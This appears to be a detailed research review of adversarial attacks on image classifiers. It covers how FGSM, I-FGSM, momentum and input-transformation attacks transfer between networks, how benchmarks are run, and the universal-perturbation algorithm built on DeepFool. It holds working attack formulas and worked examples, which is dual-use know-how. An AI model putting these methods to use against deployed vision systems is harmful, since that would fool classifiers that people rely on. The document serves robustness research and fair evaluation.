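I-FGSM is much stronger than FGSM in a white-box test but usually weaker in a transfer test. A new attack can therefore beat I-FGSM by a wide margin and still transfer worse than an attack from 2017.

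### How far I-FGSM falls behind

The broadest comparison comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, who collected more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of ε = 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps of 1.6/255. The surrogate was usually ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They tested the images on 13 models: ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers (which divide an image into patches and weigh them against each other) and five defences. These are some of the success rates:

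| Model tested | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.0% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 13 models | 30.3% | 27.7% |
| Average without the surrogate | 28.7% | 21.7% |

FGSM did better than I-FGSM on all 12 models other than the surrogate, ResNet-50. The published averages include the surrogate, where I-FGSM's near-perfect score offsets much of its poor transfer to the other models. Without the surrogate, the gap grows from 2.6 to 7.0 points.

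Wang and colleagues count every image with a wrong label after the attack as a success, including any that the model already mislabelled. The success rate on the adversarially trained network hardly changes between FGSM and I-FGSM, so most of the 40% is probably mistakes that the network makes without an attack.

The reversal also occurs with networks other than ResNet-50. Dong and colleagues built adversarial examples on four ImageNet networks and tested each set on six others. I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM in only two of the 24 combinations. When examples built on Inception v3 were tested on a 152-layer ResNet, for instance, FGSM succeeded on 25.3% of images and I-FGSM on 16.2%.

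A study of medical images seems to contradict this, but it is weak evidence about which attack transfers best. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same transfer rate, between 80.5% and 81.4%, for FGSM, I-FGSM and every other attack built on a single surrogate. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and tested on tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays without further training. On the convolutional networks, transfer success stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the budget grew from 2/255 to 32/255. These networks were probably mislabelling most of the images even without an attack.

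### Is it overfitting?

The usual explanation is overfitting. A network overfits when it learns accidental details of its training data and then does badly on new data. According to Dong and colleagues, I-FGSM similarly overfits to the surrogate because it greedily follows the surrogate's gradient at every step and can end at a local peak of the loss that other networks don't share. FGSM's single step "underfits" the surrogate and often fails to fool even that model, but its cruder direction transfers better to other networks.

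Smaller perturbations may explain part of the gap. In the benchmark, ten steps of 1.6 levels add up to exactly 16, so a pixel that reverses direction at any step can't reach the edge of the budget. If the sign were random at every step, pixels would end an average of about 4 levels from their original values, whereas FGSM moves almost every pixel the full 16. Kurakin and colleagues also noticed that their iterative attacks didn't always end at the edge, even when they ran a few more steps than were needed to reach it.

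Perturbation size can't fully explain how well attacks transfer, though. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, ran I-FGSM for 200 steps of ε/2, more than enough for every pixel to reach the ε limit, yet it had the lowest average success rate of the 20 attacks they compared. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, many iterative attacks transfer much better than FGSM. No attack with the same ε can move a pixel further than FGSM does, so their advantage must come from choosing better directions.

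A high success rate on the surrogate doesn't in itself hurt transfer. Most of the attacks that transfer well also fool the surrogate, ResNet-50, on nearly every image. Transfer seems to depend on how an attack achieves that rate. Zheng and colleagues, like several groups before them, argue that an adversarial example should lie in a flat region, where the surrogate's loss stays high if the image changes a little. Another network's loss surface is a somewhat distorted version of the surrogate's. A small distortion can move a narrow peak away from the image, but a broad peak will probably still cover it.

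Their experiments with their own attack, DRAP, also suggest that the choice of surrogates can matter more than flatness. DRAP uses 200 surrogates, which are versions of five networks saved during further training. The five include ordinary and adversarially trained networks, some convolutional and some similar to transformers. Removing the part of the attack that seeks flat regions lowered its average success rate from 46.1% to 43.6%. Removing all the ordinarily trained convolutional surrogates lowered its success rate against targets of that kind from 80.3% to 47.8%. The comparison somewhat understates the value of flatness, since an attack on 200 networks is already unlikely to overfit to any one of them. But an attack can also fail to transfer because the target is a different sort of network from the surrogates, and a better update rule can only partly correct for that.

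### Printing and photographing the examples

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the photographs automatically, and gave them to the same Inception v3 network they had used to build the attacks. They held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light and deliberately did not control the angle or distance carefully.

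They measured the damage with a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that stop working after a transformation T:

d = Σ C(x)·(1 − C(x′))·C(T(x′)) / Σ C(x)·(1 − C(x′))

Here x is a clean image, x′ is its adversarial version, and C is 1 if the network gives the correct label and 0 otherwise. Both sums run over all the images. The denominator counts the images that the network labels correctly when clean but incorrectly after the attack. The numerator counts how many of these it labels correctly again after the transformation. If the attack fools the network on 50 images and the network labels 10 of them correctly in the photographs, the destruction rate is 20%.

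At ε = 16 they found the following:

| Attack | Correct labels before printing | Correct labels in photographs | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| I-FGSM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely-class method, iterated | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The order of the attacks reverses completely between the digital images and the photographs. The iterated least-likely-class method left almost no correct labels in the digital images and the most in the photographs. Each experiment used only 102 images, so the FGSM rate for random images is based on about 50 successful attacks, but the differences are large. FGSM examples also became more fragile at smaller budgets, with a destruction rate on random images of 61.1% at ε = 2, compared with 71.7% for I-FGSM.

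Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of perturbation. Iterative attacks find subtle patterns that depend on exact combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb. The test on selected images supports this. It used only images on which the digital attack had worked and the network gave its wrong label a probability of at least 0.8. With FGSM, these confident errors were harder to undo, as one would expect, but with I-FGSM the destruction rate rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. The network's high confidence under the iterative attack apparently depended on fine adjustments that the camera couldn't reproduce.

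They also applied simpler changes digitally. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and I-FGSM examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative attacks. These results fit the overfitting account, although the size of the perturbation may again contribute, since a pattern that moves every pixel by 16 levels is harder to blur away than a smaller one.

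### Momentum

Dong and colleagues proposed the best-known remedy, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). I-FGSM uses only the latest gradient, whereas MI-FGSM keeps a running sum m of all the gradients so far:

m_(t+1) = μ · m_t + ∇L(x_t, y) / ‖∇L(x_t, y)‖₁
x_(t+1) = clip( x_t + α · sign(m_(t+1)) )

The sum starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much older gradients count. With μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1, a common choice, it never discounts old gradients. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm keeps a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the sum.

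Suppose one pixel's normalised gradient entries over four steps are 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. I-FGSM moves the pixel up twice, down once and up again, so it ends two steps above its original value. With μ = 1, the running sum is 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, which is always positive, so MI-FGSM moves the pixel up four times. Momentum thus keeps the pixel moving in the same direction through brief gradient reversals, which are more likely than the main trend to be specific to one network's loss surface. It also uses more of the perturbation budget.

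MI-FGSM's gain in transferability is large for an attack that needs no extra gradients. It transferred better than both FGSM and I-FGSM in all 24 combinations that Dong and colleagues tested. When attacks were transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, the success rates were 48.8% for MI-FGSM, 28.2% for FGSM and 22.8% for I-FGSM. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM's average success rate, excluding the surrogate, is 33.1%, 4.4 points above FGSM's.

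Dong and colleagues also attacked several surrogates at once by averaging their logits before computing the loss. An image that fools several networks is more likely to exploit something they have in common. This combination won both the untargeted and the targeted attack competitions at NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. When Wang and colleagues used such an ensemble, with four convolutional surrogates instead of one, the success rate rose from 28.1% to 65.3% against Swin and from 14.5% to 32.2% against ViT.

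### Averaging over nearby points and altered images

A remedy that takes more computation is to calculate several gradients at each step. Variance tuning samples random points around the current image, averages their gradients, and corrects the current gradient by its difference from that average. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the current gradient cancels out, so each step follows the average gradient of the neighbourhood. Averaging mostly removes details of the loss surface that exist at only one point. Adding variance tuning to MI-FGSM gives VMI-FGSM.

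Other attacks alter the image before computing the gradient. The diverse inputs method (DIM) resizes it at random and pads it back to a fixed size, so the perturbation has to work at many scales and positions. The scale-invariant method (SIM) averages gradients over copies with scaled pixel values. The translation-invariant method (TIM) aims at a perturbation that works on shifted copies of the image. Instead of processing every copy, it smooths the gradient with a blurring filter, which has a similar effect. The versions of DIM, SIM and TIM below all build on MI-FGSM:

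| Attack | Average of all 13 models | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| TIM | 38.8% | 33.9% |
| SIM | 47.9% | 43.5% |
| DIM | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 90.4% |

MEF did best among the benchmark's attacks that change only how the gradient is computed. It searches for flat regions by sampling around the worst points near the current image. OPS, which combines many random transformations with random perturbations, did best of all the untargeted attacks that used ResNet-50 alone.

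TIM is barely better than MI-FGSM on average, but its effect varies widely between targets. It raised the success rate from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, but lowered it from 28.1% to 19.0% against Swin, an ordinary transformer. Testing TIM only on defences would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from testing it only on ordinary transformers.

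These gains require more computation, which the table doesn't show. Curl and colleagues ran VMI-FGSM with 20 sampled points per step, as in the original version. Including the gradient at the image itself, a ten-step attack computes 21 gradients per step, or 210 in total, compared with ten for MI-FGSM. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) varied the number of samples for VMI-FGSM and three similar attacks. Most of the improvement came within the first 15 samples, and the paper used 20 as a compromise between success and running time.

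Wang and colleagues also cover attacks that replace the cross-entropy loss with one that disturbs the network's intermediate features. The best of these averaged 71.6%. Other attacks change the surrogate. One of them, DRA, trains the surrogate further so that its gradients reflect the distribution of the data more closely. DRA averaged 86.4% and reached 70.8% against the adversarially trained network, compared with 60.9% for OPS. A third group trains a second network to produce perturbations directly, and the best of these attacks averaged about 75%.

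### New attacks that lose to old ones

Many attacks in the benchmark that were published as improvements don't beat older ones. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM in the results table have a lower average than its 52.7%, and three of those ten, including AI-FGTM at 36.3%, are also below MI-FGSM. Among input transformation attacks, DEM, an early extension of DIM that averages gradients over several resized copies, reached 68.1%, and seven of the 15 attacks listed after it did worse.

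Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers left out relevant baselines or compared an input transformation with a plain gradient attack. That is plausible, but a low rank doesn't always mean that the original claim was false. One of the ten attacks, I-FGS²M, gives pixels with different gradient sizes different step lengths. It averaged 31.4% in the benchmark, compared with 27.7% for I-FGSM, so it improves on the attack it modifies, though it isn't a strong transfer attack. An attack that needs one gradient per step can also be useful even if it performs worse than one that needs 21. Wang is an author of VMI-FGSM and so has some interest in its standing as the attack to beat, but the benchmark's code is public and several later attacks easily beat VMI-FGSM.

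The results for targeted attacks, which ran for 300 steps, match the accompanying text less closely. Wang and colleagues write that input transformations designed for targeted attacks generally outperform those designed for untargeted ones, and they single out Everywhere Attack, which had an average success rate of 41.3%. But their table also includes L2T, a method from the untargeted literature that learns a combination of transformations. L2T averaged 56.6% on the same targeted task and did at least as well as Everywhere Attack on every model. Both methods succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the adversarially trained network. Making an unfamiliar network give one particular wrong label is still much harder than making it give any wrong label.

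### Ten steps or two hundred

Untargeted transfer tests usually use ten steps, often at ε = 16/255. Extra steps can substantially weaken a transfer attack, because the attacker can't see the target's loss and so doesn't know which image is best. In a white-box attack, the tester can avoid this problem by keeping the best image found.

*SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, criticises the fixed number of steps. It found that most attacks transfer better when run for longer, so stopping them all at ten can hide their best performance. It recommends running each attack until its success rate levels off and comparing attacks at equal running time. But some attacks got worse with more steps, and *SoK* notes that a real attacker can't know the best number in advance. A tester who picks the step count with the highest success on the targets uses information that such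 an attacker wouldn't have.

Zheng and colleagues used a much smaller budget of 4/255, with a step size of 2/255 and 200 steps for most attacks. They stopped MI-FGSM and two other attacks that accumulate gradients after ten steps, because further steps made them worse. The formula for MI-FGSM suggests that this happens because every past gradient keeps its full weight when μ = 1. By step 100, the newest gradient is only one of a hundred terms of equal size, so the attack keeps moving the image in its old direction and hardly responds to the gradient at the current image.

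The two protocols produce very different rankings. Here are the average success rates on models other than the surrogates:

| Attack | Wang and colleagues: 16/255, 10 steps | Zheng and colleagues: 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 21.7% | 22.2% (200 steps) |
| MI-FGSM | 33.1% | 30.1% (10 steps) |
| Variance tuning | 48.8% | 24.2% (200 steps) |
| PGN | 68.2% | 34.5% (200 steps) |
| MEF | 75.7% | 30.1% (200 steps) |

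PGN, like MEF, searches for flat regions of the loss. MEF more than doubles the success rate of MI-FGSM in the first protocol and ties with it in the second. Variance tuning clearly outperforms MI-FGSM in the first protocol and clearly underperforms it in the second, although Zheng and colleagues call their version VT-FGSM and may have run it without momentum.

We can't attribute all of this to the number of steps, because other settings also differed. Zheng and colleagues used five surrogates where Wang and colleagues used one, and 31 targets, many of them adversarially trained. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) found that changing the budget alone can reorder attacks. We therefore can't tell from the two sets of results which change mattered most.

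### A fair baseline for a transfer claim

I-FGSM and plain PGD are poor baselines for a claim about transfer. They come last or nearly last in both protocols, and in the benchmark even a single FGSM step transfers better than I-FGSM. MI-FGSM is the minimum for a fair comparison. It takes the same compute as I-FGSM, is simple to implement, and performs well under both protocols if it stops after about ten steps. FGSM is also worth reporting because it takes only one gradient, and an iterative attack that transfers worse than FGSM has an obvious problem.

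Beating MI-FGSM isn't enough for a new attack that computes many gradients per step. It should also beat VMI-FGSM, or DIM and DEM if it transforms the input, using a comparable amount of computation. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend comparing attacks within their own category and reporting the computation each one needs.

Researchers also have to run the baseline themselves, because figures from different papers rarely match. *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (2023) reports that plain PGD examples built on a ResNet-50 at 16/255 fooled Inception v3 in 36.4% of cases. In the benchmark, the rate for I-FGSM was 17.7% with the same budget and architectures. A new attack that scored 30% would far exceed the second figure but fall short of the first.

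The surrogate's weights could account for some of that difference. Wang and colleagues advise using the newer weights for the ResNet models in torchvision, a widely used software library, because these are more robust than the old ones. They also advise saving the adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, since ten steps of 1.6 levels can leave fractional pixel values that such files can't hold. They accept either PNG or JPG. PNG only rounds the values, while JPG also applies lossy JPEG compression, which was among the changes that destroyed many of Kurakin and colleagues' iterative examples. A comparison that saves one attack's images as PNG and another's as JPG would therefore favour the first for reasons unrelated to transfer.

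## How the original algorithm computes a universal perturbation

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that can be added to many different images to fool a classifier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build it with an algorithm that goes through a set of images. Whenever the current pattern fails to fool the classifier on an image, the algorithm adds to the pattern the smallest change that makes it succeed on that image.

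### Two constraints and a loop

Write v for the pattern and k(x) for the label that the network gives to an image x. The pattern has to meet two constraints:

- The size of v, in a chosen norm, is at most ε.
- k(x + v) differs from k(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of natural images.

Here δ is the share of images that may keep their predicted label, not a perturbation. With δ = 0.2, the pattern has to change the predicted label of at least 80% of images. Neither constraint depends on the true label, so the attacker needs a set of images, but they can be unlabeled.

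Nobody can check the second constraint on all natural images. The algorithm therefore works on a finite set X, in the hope that the pattern will also fool the network on other images. It starts with v = 0 and repeats the following pass:

1. Take the next image x in X. If v already changes its label, skip it.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest push r, in the ℓ2 norm, that makes k(x + v + r) differ from k(x).
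3. Add r to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, project it back.
5. At the end of the pass, stop if v changes the labels of at least a share 1 − δ of X.

Projection clips each entry of v under an ℓ∞ budget, as in PGD, and scales v down by a common factor under an ℓ2 budget. Step 2 uses the shortest push in the ℓ2 norm in both cases, so the choice of budget affects only the projection.

The algorithm stops at the first universal perturbation that reaches the target fooling rate, rather than searching for the smallest one or the one with the highest fooling rate. A published fooling rate may therefore be lower than the method could have reached with a higher target.

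### DeepFool

The push comes from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an earlier attack by three of the same four researchers, designed to find the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label. Unlike an iterative sign attack, DeepFool has no budget and moves the image toward the nearest decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie for the highest logit.

If the logits are linear in the pixels, each boundary between two classes is flat and the distance to it has a simple formula. Let y be the image's current label. For every other class i, compute

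- d_i, the logit of i minus the logit of y, which is negative or zero;
- w_i, the gradient of that difference with respect to the pixels.

The distance to the boundary with class i is |d_i| / ‖w_i‖₂. DeepFool picks the class for which this is smallest and moves straight to its boundary:

r = (|d_i| / ‖w_i‖₂²) · w_i

The logits of a real network are not linear, so this step may fall short of the boundary. DeepFool then recomputes the logits and gradients at the new point and steps again until the label changes. Because the steps can converge to a point exactly on the boundary, DeepFool finally multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. In the original experiments, it usually needed fewer than three steps.

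DeepFool can also minimise the ℓ∞ norm. The step then becomes (|d_i| / ‖w_i‖₁) · sign(w_i), which moves every pixel by the same amount, as FGSM does. The universal algorithm doesn't use this version, even when it limits the ℓ∞ norm of the universal perturbation.

DeepFool's perturbations are small but not the smallest possible. The method is greedy, and its inventors say it isn't guaranteed to find the optimum. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) measured how far the perturbations are from minimal. If a perturbation were minimal, shrinking it slightly would restore the original label. On a CIFAR-10 network, the fooling rate fell sharply only after they had shrunk the perturbations by about 10%, and the factor of 1.02 explains little of that. DeepFool's perturbations also often don't meet the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest path would. Their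 improved attack lowered the median ℓ2 size from 0.15 to 0.10 but needed 32 gradients per image instead of 14.

Dai and Shu (2019) argue in *Fast-UAP* that the smallest push is the wrong one to add, because choosing it takes no account of the direction in which v already points. If the push and v point in opposing directions, adding the push makes v smaller, and the algorithm loses some of the progress it made on earlier images.

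### Three images with two pixels each

Take a classifier with three classes, A, B and C. Its logits are x1 for A, x2 for B and the constant 0.6 for C. The set X contains three images, and the budget is ε = 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm. (The example ignores the limits on valid pixel values.)

- Image 1 is (1, 0.2), with label A.
- Image 2 is (0.2, 1), with label B.
- Image 3 is (0.3, 0.3), with label C.

For image 1, the logit of C is 0.4 below that of A, and the gradient of the difference is (−1, 0), so the boundary with C is 0.4 away. The logit of B is 0.8 below that of A, and the gradient of that difference is (−1, 1), whose length is √2, so the boundary with B is 0.8/√2 = 0.57 away. The boundary with C is closer, so DeepFool pushes the image toward it by (−0.4, 0), which becomes (−0.408, 0) after multiplying by 1.02. The push for image 2 is the mirror image of this one.

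| Update | Push | v after the update | Labels of images 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (0, 0) | A, B, C |
| Image 1 | (−0.408, 0) | (−0.408, 0) | C, B, C |
| Image 2 | (0, −0.408) | (−0.408, −0.408) | C, C, C |
| Image 3 | (0.722, 0) | (0.314, −0.408) | A, C, A |

After two updates, v has changed two of the three labels. Image 3 still has its original label, C, and v has moved it further from the other classes, to (−0.108, −0.108). Both boundaries are now 0.708 away. If DeepFool breaks the tie in favour of A, it increases x1 by 0.708 × 1.02 = 0.722. This changes the label of image 3 but returns image 1 to A, so the fooling rate is still two out of three after the third update.

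It also made v shorter, as Dai and Shu describe. Its ℓ2 length fell from 0.577 to 0.515.

The second pass pushes image 1 back to C, which again leaves image 3 with its original label. B is now slightly nearer to image 3 than A is, so the push for image 3 raises x2 and returns image 2 to its original label, B. The third pass changes the label of image 2 again, but image 1 returns to its original label. From then on, the two images alternate in keeping their original labels.

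No pattern within the budget can change all three labels:

- To change the label of image 1, v must bring x1 below 0.6 or below x2. The first requires v1 < −0.4. For the second, x2 can reach at most 0.7, so v1 must be below −0.3. Either way, v1 < −0.3.
- By the same argument, image 2 requires v2 < −0.3.
- Image 3 changes its label only if x1 or x2 rises above 0.6, which requires v1 > 0.3 or v2 > 0.3.

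These conditions contradict each other, and a larger budget wouldn't resolve the conflict. For instance, if v1 is above 0.3, image 1's label can change from A only to B. That requires v2 to exceed v1 by more than 0.8, and then image 2 keeps its label B.

The highest possible fooling rate is therefore two thirds. If the attacker accepts this rate, for example by setting δ = 0.4, the algorithm stops after the first pass. If δ is below one third, it never stops, because the published version has no limit on passes.

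### No guarantee of progress

In the example, the algorithm fails because no solution exists for those images. It can also fail when a good pattern does exist, because each push takes only one image into account. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the outer loop has no guarantee of convergence.

Projection is a second way the algorithm can lose progress. With ε = 0.35 in the example, clipping would cut the first push from −0.408 to −0.35 and leave image 1 at x1 = 0.65, still in class A. Kühne and Tödtli (2020), in *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, note that projection can also undo successes on earlier images.

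As safeguards, the version in a widely used software library limits the number of passes and adds a push only if the push changes the current image's label (*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, 2018). However, it checks the label before projection and doesn't test whether other images revert to their original labels. The last pattern may also be worse than an earlier one, so a simple further precaution is to record the fooling rate after each pass and keep the best pattern.

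### Results on ImageNet

Besides the ℓ∞ budget of 10 levels, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked their six ImageNet networks with an ℓ2 budget of 2,000. Both are about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average image. The 10,000 images in X came to about ten per class. The fooling rates on X and on the validation images were as follows:

| Network | ℓ∞ = 10, on X | ℓ∞ = 10, validation | ℓ2 = 2,000, on X | ℓ2 = 2,000, validation |
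|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 86.9% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

The rates on X and on the validation images differ by at most 2.4 points, so patterns computed from 10,000 images hardly overfit. Random patterns are far weaker, and on CaffeNet, random vectors with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed the labels of only 10% of the validation images.

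The ranking of the networks depends on the norm. VGG-16 is among the most resistant under the ℓ∞ budget and the most vulnerable under the ℓ2 budget.

A universal perturbation needs a much larger budget than a perturbation for one image. In the DeepFool experiments, the average perturbation's ℓ2 norm was 0.27% of the image's norm on CaffeNet and 0.19% on GoogLeNet. The universal budget of 4% is roughly 15 times the CaffeNet figure and 21 times the GoogLeNet figure.

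### The same pattern on other networks

Each pattern was also a transfer attack on the other five networks. This table gives the fooling rates at ℓ∞ = 10 for each source, the network that supplied the gradients:

| Source | On the source itself | Average on the other five | Lowest on another network | Highest on another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% (CaffeNet) | 73.1% (VGG-19) |
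| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% (GoogLeNet) | 73.5% (VGG-16) |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 50.4% | 42.1% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 71.8% (CaffeNet) |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 49.9% | 39.9% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 74.0% (VGG-F) |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 47.1% | 45.5% (VGG-19) | 50.5% (GoogLeNet) |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 42.9% | 39.2% (VGG-16) | 46.2% (VGG-F) |

On other networks, the fooling rate ranges from 39.2% to 74.0%. The highest rates are between two pairs of closely related networks, VGG-16 with VGG-19 and VGG-F with CaffeNet.

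A pattern's success rate on its source network does not reliably predict how well it transfers. The patterns from VGG-16 and VGG-19 have the lowest success rates on their own networks, but they average 62% and 61% on the other five. GoogLeNet's pattern has a similar rate on its own network but averages only 43% on the other five. A paper that compares how well a new universal attack transfers with how well the original does should therefore use the same source network for both.

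### How many images the algorithm needs

With only 500 images in X, fewer than one per ImageNet class, the algorithm still produced a pattern that changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of the validation images. This shows that the pattern generalises to classes with no images in X, though using 10,000 images raised the rate to 78.9%.

Other measurements suggest that the original algorithm needs thousands of images to reach intermediate fooling rates. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) used a different method with 64 images and reached best rates of 44% to 60% on three networks. They estimate that the original algorithm needs about 3,000 images for similar rates. Dai and Shu reran the original algorithm on seven networks. It needed about 6,500 images to reach 60% on ResNet-50, and it never reached 80% on three of the networks.

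The pattern can also overfit when there is little data. Radji (2022), in the student project *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, used 1,000 images from VOC2012, a dataset with 20 classes. The target fooling rate was 80%, but the algorithm reached only 56% on those images and about 40% on the whole validation set. The validation set included those 1,000 images, so the rate on new images alone must have been lower than on the whole set.

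A fooling rate for this baseline therefore means little without the size of X, and the tester should measure it on images outside X.

### Many patterns from one set

The order of the images matters because each push depends on the pattern so far. If the algorithm processes image 3 before images 1 and 2 in the three-image example, the first pass ends at v = (−0.414, −0.408) instead of (0.314, −0.408). Both patterns change two of the three labels, but they fail on different images.

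Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled X in five ways and obtained five different patterns for GoogLeNet. The normalised inner product between any two of them, which is 1 for patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for patterns at right angles, never exceeded 0.1. The patterns look alike, however, and 0.1 isn't negligible for images of this size. Two random patterns with 150,528 values, the number in a 224 × 224 colour image, would typically have an inner product of about 0.003.

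Because of this variety, a defence's resistance to one pattern is weak evidence that it will resist another. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-F on ten such patterns, a newly computed one still had a fooling rate of 76.2%. The variety also means that an attack's small lead over a single run of the baseline may be due to chance. Kühne and Tödtli wanted to report a mean and standard deviation over several runs but lacked the computing power.

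### What happens when others run it

Two groups repeated the ℓ∞ experiment with 10,000 images and the same budget of 10 levels. Their fooling rates differ a good deal from the original ones and from each other:

| Source and tested network | Original | Dai and Shu | Kühne and Tödtli |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F on itself | 93.7% | not tested | 90% |
| GoogLeNet on itself | 78.9% | 87.0% | 82% |
| VGG-16 on itself | 78.3% | 77.3% | 59% |
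| VGG-19 on itself | 77.8% | 76.1% | 54% |
| ResNet-152 on itself | 84.0% | not tested | 73% |
| VGG-16 on GoogLeNet | 56.5% | 65.5% | 60% |
| GoogLeNet on VGG-16 | 39.2% | 20.7% | 16% |

Dai and Shu came within two points of the original on both VGG networks, so those results are reproducible. They set the target to 100% and ran the algorithm until the fooling rate stopped rising, which may be why they did better on GoogLeNet. The result for transferring GoogLeNet's pattern to VGG-16 looks less reliable, since both groups found about half the original rate or less.

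Kühne and Tödtli blame their lower rates on details that the original paper doesn't document. They had to choose the number of passes (20), the maximum number of DeepFool steps per push (ten), and how many class boundaries DeepFool should consider. The formula uses all the boundaries, which on ImageNet means computing a thousand gradients at every step, and they found this infeasible. Considering more classes generally raised the fooling rate. The original paper also doesn't specify the networks' weights.

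Another possible cause is that their program rescales the whole pattern to the required norm, as their pseudocode does, instead of clipping individual values like the original. Suppose ε is 10, one value of v has reached 20 and all the others are at 8. Clipping reduces the 20 to 10 and leaves the rest at 8, whereas rescaling halves every value, so the rest fall to 4. Rescaling would leave much of the ℓ∞ budget unused. That would fit the weak results on VGG-16 and VGG-19, though not the good one on GoogLeNet.

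Even the original code can give a weaker baseline under a tighter limit. Shafahi and colleagues ran it with ε = 10 on 5,000 images and stopped after ten passes. Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 36.0% on VGG-16 and from 69.7% to 40.7% on GoogLeNet. An image that is still labelled correctly has usually kept its label, so the fooling rates were probably no higher than about 65% and 60%, well below the published 78.3% and 78.9%. Shafahi and colleagues gave their own attack the same images and number of passes, so the comparison is fair under those conditions, but it doesn't show the original algorithm's best performance.

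### Expensive to compute, free to apply

The algorithm took 6,076 seconds to run on VGG-16 and 9,856 seconds on GoogLeNet. Zhang and colleagues say it is slow because it uses DeepFool, one of the slower single-image attacks, and because it processes one image at a time, so the computation grows in proportion to the size of X. Later methods process images in batches and are both faster and stronger. One of them, from *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023), reaches an average fooling rate of 95.95%.

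Applying v needs no gradient, so one person can compute it for others to use. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published patterns for pretrained ImageNet networks along with their code, so a tester can try one on a new classifier in minutes. But a downloaded pattern was computed on a different network, so adding it to the test images is a transfer attack. Testers can expect fooling rates like those between different networks in the original experiments, which ranged from 39% to 74%. A white-box test of a new defence requires running the algorithm again with the defended network's gradients.

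## Later universal attacks and their gains over the original

The original algorithm updates its pattern one image at a time, and each update can undo an earlier one. Most later attacks instead increase a measure of how badly the pattern disturbs the network, using many images at once. A few use no images. The reported fooling rates of later attacks are much higher, but the size of the gain depends a good deal on who ran the original algorithm.

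### A sign attack on many images at once

Shafahi and colleagues wanted an attack cheap enough to use while training a network. They look for the pattern v within the budget that gives the highest average loss over a set of images. They split the set into small batches and update v after each batch B:

v ← clip( v + α · sign( average of ∇L(x + v, y) over the images x in B ) )

If the batch always held the same single image, this would be I-FGSM, except that the clip enforces only the budget, not the valid pixel range. With more images, it is an iterative sign attack that uses the average gradient. Suppose one pixel's gradient entries on three images are 0.6, −0.1 and −0.2. The average is 0.1, so the pixel value goes up, even though the gradients on two of the three images would lower it.

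When an attack averages the loss over many images, one image can dominate the average, because cross-entropy loss has no upper limit. Single-image attacks don't have this problem. For example, with three images and a ten-class network, one pattern might produce losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 30, and another 4, 4 and 4. The first has the higher average, 10.07, but fools the network on only one image. The second fools it on all three, because a loss of 4 leaves the true class a probability of 1.8%, so at least one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability.

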